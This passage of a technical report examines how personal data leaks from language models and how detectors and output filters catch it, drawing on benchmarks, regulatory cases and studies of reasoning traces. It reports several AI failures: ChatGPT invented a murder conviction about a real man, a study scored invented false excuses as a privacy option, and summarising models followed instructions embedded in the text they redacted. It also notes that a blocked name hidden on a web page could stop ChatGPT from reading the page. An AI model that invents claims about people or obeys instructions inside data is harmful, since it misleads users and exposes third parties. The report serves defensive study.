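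Other research suggests that models have learned a good deal about privacy norms. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) examined the activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, of four small models. A simple classifier could use these numbers to tell appropriate flows from inappropriate ones almost perfectly on synthetic examples. The recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle each had a separate pattern in the activations. Yet one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-played scenarios. Adjusting its activations along all three patterns reduced the figure to 5%.

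The examples came from templates, so the classifier may partly have learned their wording. It did worse on ConfAIde, but still far better than chance. The findings are compatible with those of Thornton and colleagues because the two studies concern different norms. A model can learn from ordinary text that friends keep each other's secrets, but it can't learn from such text which nurse is looking after Marta today.

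### What an output filter needs as input

To apply contextual integrity, a filter needs the detector's marks and several facts from elsewhere. For the nurse who is about to give Marta an injection, they might be:

| Input | Example | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's role | Nurse | The login |
| Link to the subject | Marta is on the nurse's list today | The appointment system |
| Purpose | To confirm her identity before an injection | The task open on the screen |
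| Origin of each detail | The birth date is from her patient record | A label on the document |
| Subject's wishes | She has asked staff not to contact her family | Her patient record |
| Rule | Nurses may see the birth dates of their own patients | The clinic's written policy |

With these inputs, the filter can show the nurse the full date and hide it from a contractor repairing the clinic's computers. If an input is missing, the safer default is to mask the date and let the nurse ask for it. Privacy Conductor likewise refuses access unless every check succeeds. But it controls only which documents reach the model, so a filter still has to check what the model writes.

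The filter also needs a rule for what to put in place of a detail it withholds. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three options in 792 scenarios in which a model writes messages for a user. For example, an employee who needs time off for a job interview could give no reason, a vague one or a false but plausible one. On a combined score for privacy and usefulness, the false reason averaged 0.76, no reason 0.73 and the vague reason 0.66, which was worse than the 0.69 for no protection. Vague reasons did badly partly because they invited follow-up questions. However, the score doesn't penalise dishonesty, and a clinic could not let a filter invent a birth date.

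These inputs are easiest to collect in software built for one task. Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate applications for uses with very different privacy needs, such as healthcare. A clinic's booking assistant has a few types of user and a few purposes, so the clinic can write most of the rules in advance. A general chatbot usually has only the user's own account of who they are and why they are asking, and it cannot check where they will send the answer.

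## Checking text that a language model has written

The source of a detail would help determine how a filter should handle it, but personal data can enter an answer by at least five routes. Suppose Marta Oyelaran's clinic has an assistant that can search its files, and a receptionist asks the assistant about her.

| Route | Example | Where else the detail occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The receptionist types Marta's phone number, and the answer includes it | The prompt |
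| Retrieval | The assistant finds her address in a letter | A file or web page |
| Memorisation | The model reproduces her email address from its training text | The training data |
| Inference | The model works out her age from the year she left school | Nowhere in that form |
| Invention | The model makes up a birth date | Nowhere |

The software around the model can trace the first two routes, because it holds the prompt and the files and can search them for the string. Training data is harder to search. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how the regulator closed a complaint from a person who wanted to know what OpenAI's training data contained about them. OpenAI explained that the data is not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, but this would not find every mention of the person. It searched for their email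 address and did not find it. OpenAI said it would filter the person's verified details out of future training runs.

Models memorise only some of their training data. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on invented clinical notes that each ended with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. They found clear signs that all three models had memorised email addresses, largely no signs for phone and patient numbers, and mixed results for names.

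Researchers have also tested a way of suppressing personal data inside the model, by adjusting internal features that seem to represent it. This worked in 17 of 36 cases by the usual measure, a fall in the probability of the memorised text. Only one case passed a stricter test, which required, among other things, at least five times the effect of a random adjustment of the same size. Developers therefore can't yet rely on this method instead of checking what the model writes.

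### Invented details about real people

Language models produce likely text, and a likely birth date can be wrong. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes the first of two complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birth date for a public figure instead of telling users that it didn't have the information. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying that correction was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything about the person. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025.

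The second complaint is more serious. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that it is unclear how ChatGPT got these details right.

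The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* includes OpenAI's reply that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had since improved with web search. noyb confirms that ChatGPT stopped producing the story once it began to look people up online, but objects that the false data may still be in the model. The Irish regulator has led the case since 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

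Invented details can count as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that under the GDPR this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. By that test, an invented murder is more likely to count in an answer to "Who is this man?" than in a short story.

### What a detector can tell about truth

A detector marks the same spans whether a statement is true or false. If a model wrote that a woman named Marta was born in 1978 when she was born in 1987, the marks would be the same as for the correct year. The marks also don't show whether Marta exists. A model may invent a name for a character in a story that hundreds of real people happen to have.

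Software can rule out some details from the text alone. A birth date of 30 February is impossible, and a card number that fails its checksum contains an error. Marta's phone number can't belong to anyone, because it is in a range that the British regulator reserves for television and radio drama, and nobody can register an address at example.org. But a detail that passes every such check may still be false, or belong to someone else.

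Comparing the answer with the prompt and the retrieved files is more useful. If Marta's birth date appears in neither, the model must have memorised, inferred or invented it, and a clinic could reasonably withhold it in all three cases. The comparison can fail if the date is in another format in the file, because a simple search may miss it. It can also fail if the model gives Marta another patient's birth date, because the name and the date both appear in the files and only the link between them is false.

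Masking identifiers would not have helped Holmen much either. He had typed his own name, so anyone reading the conversation would still have known whom the accusation was about. To protect him, the filter would have had to recognise an unsupported accusation, which is a different task from detecting personal data.

### Where the filter sits

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for companies with two filters. The input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model. It blocks the most sensitive material, such as passwords, asks the user to confirm less risky items, and replaces low-risk ones with placeholders. The output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. It can have the answer rephrased or have the model write a new one under tighter instructions, and it sends the answer to a human reviewer only if that fails.

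Once a prompt has reached an outside company's model, an output filter can't undo the disclosure. But an input filter can't remove what the model memorised in training or stop it from inventing a birth date, so only an output filter can check details from all five routes.

The filter also has to cover every channel through which text leaves the system. An agent can put personal data in an email, a web search or a shared document without showing it in the chat. Some systems also display or store the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. If the filter checks only the final answer, a phone number can remain in the reasoning or the log.

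### The problem of streaming

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. A detector that works well on finished text may therefore be too late. Marta's phone number might arrive in four pieces, as "0151", "496", "073" and "2". The pattern for a phone number may not match until the last piece arrives, when the user has already seen ten of the eleven digits.

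If text is displayed as the model generates it, a filter that waits for all sixteen digits of a card number before running the Luhn check may act too late. The reader may already have seen the first fifteen digits, which are enough to calculate the last.

The safest approach is to hold back the whole answer until the filter has checked it. If the model writes 60 tokens a second, the user will wait ten seconds for a 600-token answer. A compromise is to hold back only the latest 30 tokens, which delays the text by half a second. This is enough to catch most phone numbers and addresses, but the filter can miss a name if the text that identifies it as one comes in the next paragraph.

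The lag matters for trained taggers too. A tag from Privacy Filter can depend on text about 1,000 tokens further on, and waiting for all of that text would take about 17 seconds at the same speed. Many answers are shorter than 1,000 tokens, so the software would have to hold back the whole answer or tag it less accurately.

The software can also stream the answer and afterwards delete any text the filter flags, but the user may already have read or copied it.

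Combinations of details are easier to handle, because the filter can still mask Marta's birth date after her name has appeared on the screen. If the birth date comes first, the filter hides her name instead.

### Blocking by name

In late 2024, ChatGPT began to stop mid-reply whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that users got an error message and had to open a new chat. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, any prompt containing the name also triggered the error, and the names of two law professors had the same effect. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. It soon fixed the error for his name, but several other names still caused it, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

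Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the names caused failures only in the ChatGPT apps and not in the API for the same models, which suggests that a separate filter was blocking them. Many of the names belonged to people who had complained about false statements by ChatGPT, including an Australian mayor. Blocking names is a crude way to stop a model from repeating an invented story, but OpenAI had told noyb that something close to this was its only option.

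Much of the harm from blocking names falls on other people. An Ars Technica article of the same title, which Kowatek reposted, estimates that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer. A teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The article adds that anyone could have stopped ChatGPT from reading a web page by putting a blocked name in the page's text. The blocks also drew attention to the people they covered, because news reports listed their names.

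### How often models repeat what they are told

Repetition is the easiest route to measure, because the tester knows exactly what was in the prompt. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested for it with 11 types of personal data, under a policy that the assistant should not restate any of them. They gave a model one invented detail, such as a phone number, and then asked for it. In half the tests they asked outright, and in the other half they told the model to explain its reasoning step by step before giving a final answer in a set format. They ran each version 100 times per type on six models.

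A response counts as a leak if the detail reappears in its reasoning or final answer. The table gives the average leakage over the 11 types.

| Model | Plain answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 77% |
| Claude Opus | 46% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56% | 99% |
| Qwen3 | 65% | 94% |
| Mixtral | 92% | 99% |
| **Average** | **52%** | **86%** |

The models repeated some types of personal data more often than others. In plain answers, they repeated names 85% of the time but card numbers only 14%. Step-by-step prompts raised leakage from 14% to 42% for card numbers, from 20% to 68% for US Social Security numbers and from 28% to 91% for email addresses. Anthropic's interface has a safety flag that is meant to mark policy violations, but it didn't activate in any of 100 trials.

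Reasoning may not explain the whole increase, because the step-by-step prompt also included a reminder that the model had received the detail and an instruction to give a final answer. Ahrend and colleagues separated these effects a little better in a second experiment, which varied the number of tokens that five of the models could spend on reasoning and used six types of data. Average leakage was 39% with no reasoning, 57% with 138 tokens and 67% with 1,035. Most models leaked more as soon as they could reason at all, then levelled off. The exception was o3, which leaked almost nothing at 138 tokens and 57% of the time at 1,035. The small limits often cut its answers short, so it may not have reached the detail.

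A leak in this sense isn't always harmful, because repeating a detail to the user who supplied it reveals nothing new. The risk is that somebody else will read the reasoning, for example in a stored log.

### Five filters compared

Ahrend and colleagues then ran five filters on the step-by-step answers. Each filter only had to flag answers that leaked a detail, not mark the exact span.

- The rules are patterns for seven of the 11 types, such as an @ sign for email addresses.
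- The word-frequency classifier learned which words and pairs of words are typical of text that contains personal data.
- GLiNER2 is a small tagger that takes the names of the types as input.
- The small judge is OpenAI's o4-mini with instructions to audit the answer.
- The large judge is Claude Opus with similar instructions.

Since a leaked card number does more damage than a leaked job title, the main score weights the types by risk:

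$$F1_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,F1_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $F1_k$ is the filter's F1 on type $k$, and $w_k$ is that type's weight. Names, sex, job titles and company names have a weight of 1. Birth dates, phone numbers, email addresses, IP addresses and MAC addresses have a weight of 3. Card numbers and Social Security numbers have a weight of 9. The weights add up to 37, so the last two types account for almost half the score.

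| Filter | Recall | Average F1 per type | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Small judge | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Large judge | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The recall of 0.56 for GLiNER2 is probably a mistake. The paper's detailed results put GLiNER2's recall between 0.90 and 0.99 for every model, with an average of about 0.96, and its risk-weighted score matches those results. On the figures above, the large judge catches the most leaks and GLiNER2 is best at catching the dangerous ones, but GLiNER2's average recall in the detailed results is higher than the large judge's.

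The rules could not detect names, sex, job titles or companies because they contained no patterns for them. Even with perfect results on the other seven types, their average recall could not have exceeded 7/11, or 0.64. Their risk-weighted score is still respectable because the four missing types carry only 4 of the 37 points and the rules caught every leaked card number.

The classifier failed on names for another reason. It can recognise only words it saw in training, and most names in the test were new to it. It caught 5 of 584 leaked names but 592 of 599 leaks of a person's sex, which use the same few words each time.

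A filter can also score high in this test by flagging almost everything. If a share *p* of the answers leak, a filter that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Such a filter would be useless in practice, but with the leakage rates that Ahrend and colleagues measured, it would average about 0.79 on the risk-weighted score, which is better than every filter in the table except GLiNER2.

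### Why the best filter depends on the model

| Model that wrote the answers | Best filter | Score | Second best | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Large judge | 0.998 | GLiNER2 | 0.982 |
| Mixtral | Large judge | 0.995 | GLiNER2 | 0.962 |
| Qwen3 | Large judge | 0.964 | GLiNER2 | 0.882 |
| o3 | GLiNER2 | 0.933 | Small judge | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus | GLiNER2 | 0.668 | Large judge | 0.566 |
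| DeepSeek-R1 | Rules | 0.637 | GLiNER2 | 0.619 |

Much of this pattern comes from how often each model leaked. Llama and Mixtral leaked in 99% of their answers, so a filter that flagged every answer would almost always be right. On Mixtral, it would have scored 0.995, the same as the large judge. The answers from o3 are a better test because more than a third were clean. GLiNER2 scored 0.93 on them, compared with about 0.57 for flagging everything, which is the best evidence that it can tell a leak from a clean answer. The large judge missed all 24 Social Security numbers that o3 leaked.

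Claude Opus never leaked a card number. Every filter gets an F1 of zero on a type with no leaks, so no filter could score above 28/37, or about 0.76, on Claude Opus's answers.

The best detector score for DeepSeek-R1 is the lowest among the six models. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that the model's long reasoning puts personal data into altered contexts that detectors fail to recognise. That may be true of the large judge, which scored 0.26 and missed all the leaked Social Security numbers and computer addresses, but GLiNER2 missed only 19 of DeepSeek-R1's 847 leaks.

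GLiNER2's problem was false alarms, and the weighting magnified their effect. DeepSeek-R1 leaked a card number in one of 100 answers, but card numbers account for 9 of the 37 points. The rules caught that leak without a false alarm and earned all 9 points. GLiNER2 caught it too, but also flagged nearly all the other answers, so its F1 for card numbers was 0.02. Without this type, the rules would have lost first place, scoring 0.52 on DeepSeek-R1 to GLiNER2's 0.81.

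### Limits of the test

All the text is in English, the personal data is synthetic, and the prompts follow templates with one detail each, whereas a real conversation contains many. Ahrend and colleagues also specified which type of data GLiNER2 and both judges should look for, information a filter would not have in a real conversation. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the leakage rates may not hold for current ones.

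The test also counts only repetition that is verbatim apart from capitalization and spacing. If the prompt gave a birth date as 14/03/1987 and the model wrote "14 March 1987", the test would count the answer as clean and would record a false alarm for a filter that caught the date.

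## Missing cues, unusual forms and rare names

Language models reword the details they repeat. An answer may give a birth date without labelling it, shorten a name to an initial or spell out a phone number in words. A detector that uses context should handle these cases better than one that matches patterns. Several tests from 2026 show how far this is true.

### Cues before the item, after it or missing

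OpenAI tested how much Privacy Filter relies on the words around an item. GPT models wrote short English examples in three versions, about 1,200 of each. In the first, a cue comes just before the item, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In the second, the cue comes just after the item. In the third, the item stands alone. The table shows recall.

| Type | Cue before | Cue after | No cue |
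|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Person | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| URL | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Account number | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Password or key | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Phone number | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Date | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Address | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| **Overall** | **0.86** | **0.71** | **0.58** |

Email addresses hardly need a cue, because nothing else looks like an email address. Dates need a cue most, because a bare "07.08.2001" could be a birthday or a delivery date. Numbers can also be ambiguous: "442 222 47571" could be a phone number, an order number or a bank account number. The filter's precision on account numbers fell from 0.89 when the cue came before the number to 0.75 without a cue, possibly because it marked some bare phone numbers as account numbers.

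Missing a bare date may not be a mistake. The answer key counts the date as personal, but a reader who saw only the date couldn't know that. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, a GLiNER2 model found 30% of the driving licence numbers in one dataset under the original labels and 87% under the paper's own labels, which take context into account.

In a chat, though, the cue is often in the user's question. If a receptionist asks for Marta Oyelaran's date of birth and the assistant replies "14 March 1987", a filter that checks only the reply gets a date with no cue. If the filter also checked the question, it would have a cue before the date. OpenAI didn't test questions as cues, so the gain may be smaller than the table suggests.

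It is less clear why a cue after the item helps so much less than one before it. Privacy Filter reads the text on both sides of an item, but OpenAI built it from a text generator that used only the preceding text, and it may still rely more on the text before an item. The training text may also have contained few cues after the item, because forms and records usually put the label before the value.

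The differences between the three columns are probably more reliable than the exact figures. In its comparison of languages, OpenAI's model card gives an English recall of 0.956 for what appear to be the same 1,181 cue-first examples that score 0.863 here. The card doesn't explain this discrepancy, or why the filter missed most addresses even with a cue.

### Distant definitions and altered formats

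A cue can also be far from the item it identifies. In another of OpenAI's tests, a user says that "marigold" will stand for their electricity account number, but gives the number only after a long unrelated chat. Recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. More examples might help over short distances, but not beyond the filter's reach of about 1,000 tokens. A general language model that reads the whole conversation doesn't have this limit, but OpenAI didn't test one.

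OpenAI also tried nine kinds of altered formatting on about 1,190 examples. Privacy Filter's recall stayed high when most of the item kept its shape, and was above 0.9 when a single character or symbol had been replaced. Recall was between 0.63 and 0.69 when unusual spacing broke the item up or the text spelled it out in words. Precision also fell, to 0.27 in the worst case, because the words people use to spell out letters include names such as Charlie and Oscar. RAT-Bench found the same weakness in a wider range of tools, which left more people identifiable when details came in non-standard forms.

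Software could reverse some of these changes before the detector runs, for instance by turning number words back into digits. It would then have to track which words each digit came from to mask the right part of the original text.

Another 178 examples described the item misleadingly, and recall on these was 0.69. In one, the writer asks people to use a personal email address, then calls it the title of a painting. A detector should ignore that description because the previous sentence makes the meaning clear. But another example presents twelve digits as a sequence of dice rolls, while the answer key treats them as a gift card number. Nobody could tell that from the text, so some of the misses may not be real errors.

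### REDACT: five detectors on the same text

OpenAI's tests cover only one detector, while *REDACT*, which researchers at the software company ServiceNow released in June 2026, compares five. It contains 13,427 invented records in 25 languages, with 324,078 labelled items of 51 types. That is about 24 items per record, far more than in most chat messages.

The researchers varied nine properties of the text, including its language, subject, format, length and difficulty. Covering every combination would have taken almost 10.9 million records, so they chose a much smaller set in which every pair of values occurred together at least once. For example, it had at least one chat transcript in Thai and one legal text with densely packed details. After they removed faulty records and near-duplicates, 98.2% of the pairs remained.

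A language model wrote each record and listed the personal data in it, and a program worked out where each item appeared. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, repaired records that failed the automatic checks. The researchers then ran the five detectors on a sample of 1,000 records, 40 in each language.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact edges | Average F1 per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 |
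| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 |

The two language models lead on every measure. On the main measure, which accepts any overlap, Privacy Filter is not far behind GPT-4.1. When span boundaries must match exactly, Privacy Filter's score drops by about two thirds and falls below GLiNER's.

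The comparison puts some detectors at a disadvantage because it converts every detector's labels into the benchmark's 51 types. For example, the benchmark has separate types for passport numbers and bank account numbers, but Privacy Filter's eight labels don't distinguish them. The answer key also marks the first and last name inside every full name as separate items, which Privacy Filter can't do. The two language models received instructions written for the 51 types, so some of their lead reflects a closer match with the answer key's labels, which isn't needed to mask personal data.

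### Partial mentions

*REDACT* also records whether each item is complete, partial or obfuscated. "John Smith" is complete, while "J. Smith" and the last four digits of a Social Security number are partial. Obfuscated items are masked or distorted.

Presidio found 23% of the complete items but only 2% of the partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. This is the benchmark's clearest case of context working better than patterns. A pattern for card numbers needs all the digits, as does a checksum, but in "the card ending 8473" the surrounding words show what the four digits are.

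Presidio found 7% of the obfuscated items, and the language models also did worse on these than on partial ones. This result is harder to interpret because the category includes both items with scanning errors, such as a letter O in place of a zero, and placeholders such as "[NAME]". Items with scanning errors are still readable, so failing to detect them should count as a miss, but failing to detect a placeholder doesn't expose anyone's data.

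### Sensitivity tiers

Each item in the benchmark also belongs to one of three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| High | Religion, ethnicity, health, allergies, sexual orientation, political party, trade union membership, crime, date of birth |
| Medium | Names, email addresses, phone numbers, addresses, passport and account numbers, passwords |
| Low | City, country of residence, nationality, job title, gender, marital status |

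Most of the high tier comes from the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, plus criminal records, which European law also treats separately. The exception is date of birth, which reveals little that is embarrassing but helps link records about the same person and establish identity, so the researchers put it in the high tier. The tiers therefore combine two kinds of risk. A passport number, for example, ranks below a birth date although it identifies its holder far more directly.

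| Detector | Recall on the high tier |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 |

Presidio did better on the low tier, where it found 23% of the items, while the other four all did best on the high tier. Presidio probably missed some items because it had no recogniser for that type of information, such as allergies, and not because of how they were worded.

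Privacy Filter's recall of 0.57 is puzzling, since the filter has no label for health, religion or politics. *REDACT* attributes much of this recall to the filter's broad labels for identity and account numbers. But the benchmark's rules put those numbers in the medium tier, so the figure is weak evidence that the filter can recognise sensitive facts.

The tiers themselves are also uncertain. Two annotators checked 510 items by hand. They rarely questioned the type, the edges or the form of an item, but they often disagreed about the tier. Their agreement on tiers was 90.5%, which sounds high, yet Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

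$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With an observed agreement of 0.905 and a kappa of 0.25, $p_e$ is about 0.87. Chance agreement would be that high if each annotator accepted about 93% of the tiers, because two people who nearly always answer "correct" will usually agree. The annotators disagreed on about 48 of the 510 items and, if they rejected tiers equally often, both rejected only about 10. So when one annotator thought a tier was wrong, the other usually didn't. The low kappa therefore means that they had little shared view of the doubtful tiers, though most of the tiers may still be correct.

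The correct tier is sometimes unclear. For example, nationality is in the low tier and ethnicity is in the high tier, but a word like "Kurdish" or "Japanese" could refer to either.

### Tests that language models wrote

*REDACT* used language models at nearly every stage. Claude Opus 4.6 helped people compile the list of 4,127 forms that items can take. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the detector with the best score, was also one of three models that rated the quality of the records, though these roles don't prove that the test favours Claude. Models may find it easier to spot personal data in text that another model wrote, especially when it states things plainly, as in "Religion: Catholic". The researchers warn that clear wording may have raised the language models' scores on the high tier. They have not yet checked whether the five detectors would rank in the same order on real text.

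The same question applies to most comparisons of this kind. *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, the evaluation on 32 benchmarks, compared the filter with GPT-4o on six personal-data datasets, which are also synthetic. GPT-4o had the higher F1 on medical questions (0.702 against 0.464), legal questions and, narrowly, financial documents. Privacy Filter scored higher on three datasets with more regular text, including one from ai4privacy where the gap was wide (0.855 against 0.543). This fits the idea that a large model helps most on free text, though exact matching may have lowered GPT-4o's scores more than the filter's.

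Privacy Filter also scored much higher in the evaluation on email addresses (0.78) and phone numbers (0.76) than on street addresses (0.49) and people's names (0.40). The average for names appears to include news and encyclopedia text in many languages, where the filter did badly. Over the five datasets of personal data with separate results for each type, names still average lower than email addresses, but the gap is smaller (0.57 against 0.71).

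### Real police reports

Better evidence comes from police reports. A California law requires prosecutors to make their initial charging decision from a version of the report without names or mentions of race. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested software for this redaction on 1,067 real narratives from 88 places across the United States. A narrative failed if the software left even one name in it.

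| Tool | Method | Narratives with a name left in |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a trained tagger | 71.3% |
| Privacy Filter | Trained tagger | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL | GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | GPT-4.1 | 11.1% |
| bc2, revised version | GPT-4.1 | 2.1% |

GABRIEL is an OpenAI toolkit that can replace names with invented ones. The researchers developed bc2 themselves, and Californian prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

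These failure rates are high partly because the narratives are long. With 20 names per narrative and independent misses, even 95% recall would leave at least one name in 64% of narratives, so Privacy Filter could have good recall on individual names and still get this result. The filter is also meant to mark only private people, so it may have left some police officers' names in place by design.

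The gap between the taggers and the language models is large, and no language model wrote the text in this case. Walia and colleagues point out that some names in police reports, such as Will, are also ordinary words. GPT-5.5 searched the redacted narratives for missed names, and the researchers used a sample of human labels to correct for its errors.

The 2.1% is probably too low for new documents, because the researchers found and fixed errors in bc2 using the same narratives. The first version's 11.1% is a fairer comparison with the other tools. It is still half of GABRIEL's rate, although GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5.4. Instructions written for one kind of document may have mattered more here than the choice of model.

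### Names that resemble something else

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on names less common than Will. Its benchmark, AmBench, contains about 12,000 real first names, surnames and full names, each one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. It excludes any name that also belongs to something real other than a person.

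One of their examples is Albanir, a rare Brazilian first name. Changing its last letter gives Albania. Suppose a language model has to remove personal data from meeting notes that include the line "We should hear from Albanir before we decide." The model can do one of three things:

1. It recognises a person's name, and the filter masks it.
2. It takes Albanir for a place. The name disappears if the filter also masks places, and stays if it masks only people.
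3. It returns nothing, and the name stays.

A detector would almost certainly mask the name of a colleague called Williams in the same notes. Albanir needs the protection more, because a company may employ several people called Williams but probably only one called Albanir.

To test this, Pham and colleagues put the names into two-sentence texts that could be about either a person or a thing. They used five texts for each kind of name, which gave about 60,000 tests. They compared the results with those for 200 of the most common American first names. The table shows recall for five of the 12 language models and for Flair, an older trained tagger.

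| Detector | Common names | Like a place | Like an organisation | Like a syndrome | Like a bacterium | Like a mineral | All rare names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
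| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Flair | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Pham and colleagues report that recall fell by 20–40%, though some models had smaller drops. Flair, which dates from 2019, beat most of the language models. A large model's broad training data may even be a handicap here, because a model trained on text about the mineral adamite can mislabel the surname Adomite as the mineral.

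The effect on masking depends on the kind of error. DeepSeek R1 labelled 54% of the organisation-like names as organisations, so a filter that also masked organisations would have hidden most of them. GPT-4o returned nothing for 84% of the mineral-like names, so a filter would have missed those whichever labels it masked.

For at least a tenth of the names, most models also detected the name in some texts but missed it in others. If a document repeats a name, such as "Albanir", a program can easily mask every occurrence once the model has found one.

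People find the texts hard too. In a survey of 204 adults, respondents identified about two thirds of the rare names as people, although the survey concentrated on names that the models often got wrong. They also mistook 40% of the real places, organisations and other things for people. Some of the texts don't contain enough information to tell whether a name refers to a person. A cautious filter would mask the doubtful word anyway, because hiding the name of a mineral usually does less harm than exposing a person.

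Newer models have closed much of the gap. In tests that Pham and colleagues added after the paper's acceptance, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash reached a recall of 0.92–0.93 on the rare names with no false alarms. Hints in the prompt also helped the older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose from 0.78 to 0.95 when its prompt included a warning about unusual names and one worked example. But the example closely resembled the test, so an ordinary warning would probably help less.

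### Text that looks like an instruction

A language model can also mistake instructions in the text it is checking for instructions it has to follow. A user might ask a chatbot to rephrase a paragraph and keep a certain name unchanged. If a second model later removes personal data from that conversation, it may follow the user's request and keep the name. The user was writing to the chatbot and did not know that another model would read the message, so no attacker is involved.

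Pham and colleagues tested this on the published prompts of Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other proper nouns. In simulated conversations with the rare names, 3.9% of the summaries contained the name, rising to 18.2% when the user had asked the chatbot to keep the name intact. For common names, the rate was 7.6% with or without the request, mainly because of names like Austin and Virginia that are also places. The request therefore made leaks more likely only when the model was already unsure whether the word was a name.

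As further safeguards, Clio groups similar summaries, discards small groups and has a model rate each group's description for privacy, so a name in one summary may never reach an analyst. But the rating step was also less reliable for rare names. In about 10% of the leaks caused by the user's request, the summary with the name scored at least as well for privacy as the one without it. The tests used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may separate instructions from data more reliably.

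A trained tagger such as Privacy Filter doesn't follow instructions, so an instruction in the text can't make it skip a name. This is one reason to run a tagger alongside a language model even where the language model is more accurate.

### Whose names detectors miss

Rare and ambiguous names are more common in some groups than in others. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, measured how often three detectors missed first names associated with different groups in the United States. They inserted the names into 32 sentences from real customer service chats. They associated a name with a group if more than 75% of the people with that name belonged to that group.

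| Names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, Asian or Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Adults, white | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| New York children, Black | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| New York children, white | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |

The adults' names in the two groups were equally common, so rarity doesn't explain Google's gap of more than 30 points. Length explains part of it. Many of the Asian names that the detectors missed most often have two letters, and some of these, such as Do, My and So, are also English words. Across all groups, the detectors missed 42% of names that have another meaning, compared with 24% of other names. But even among such names, they missed Blessing, a name associated with Black people, much more often than Joy, and Egypt more often than Georgia.

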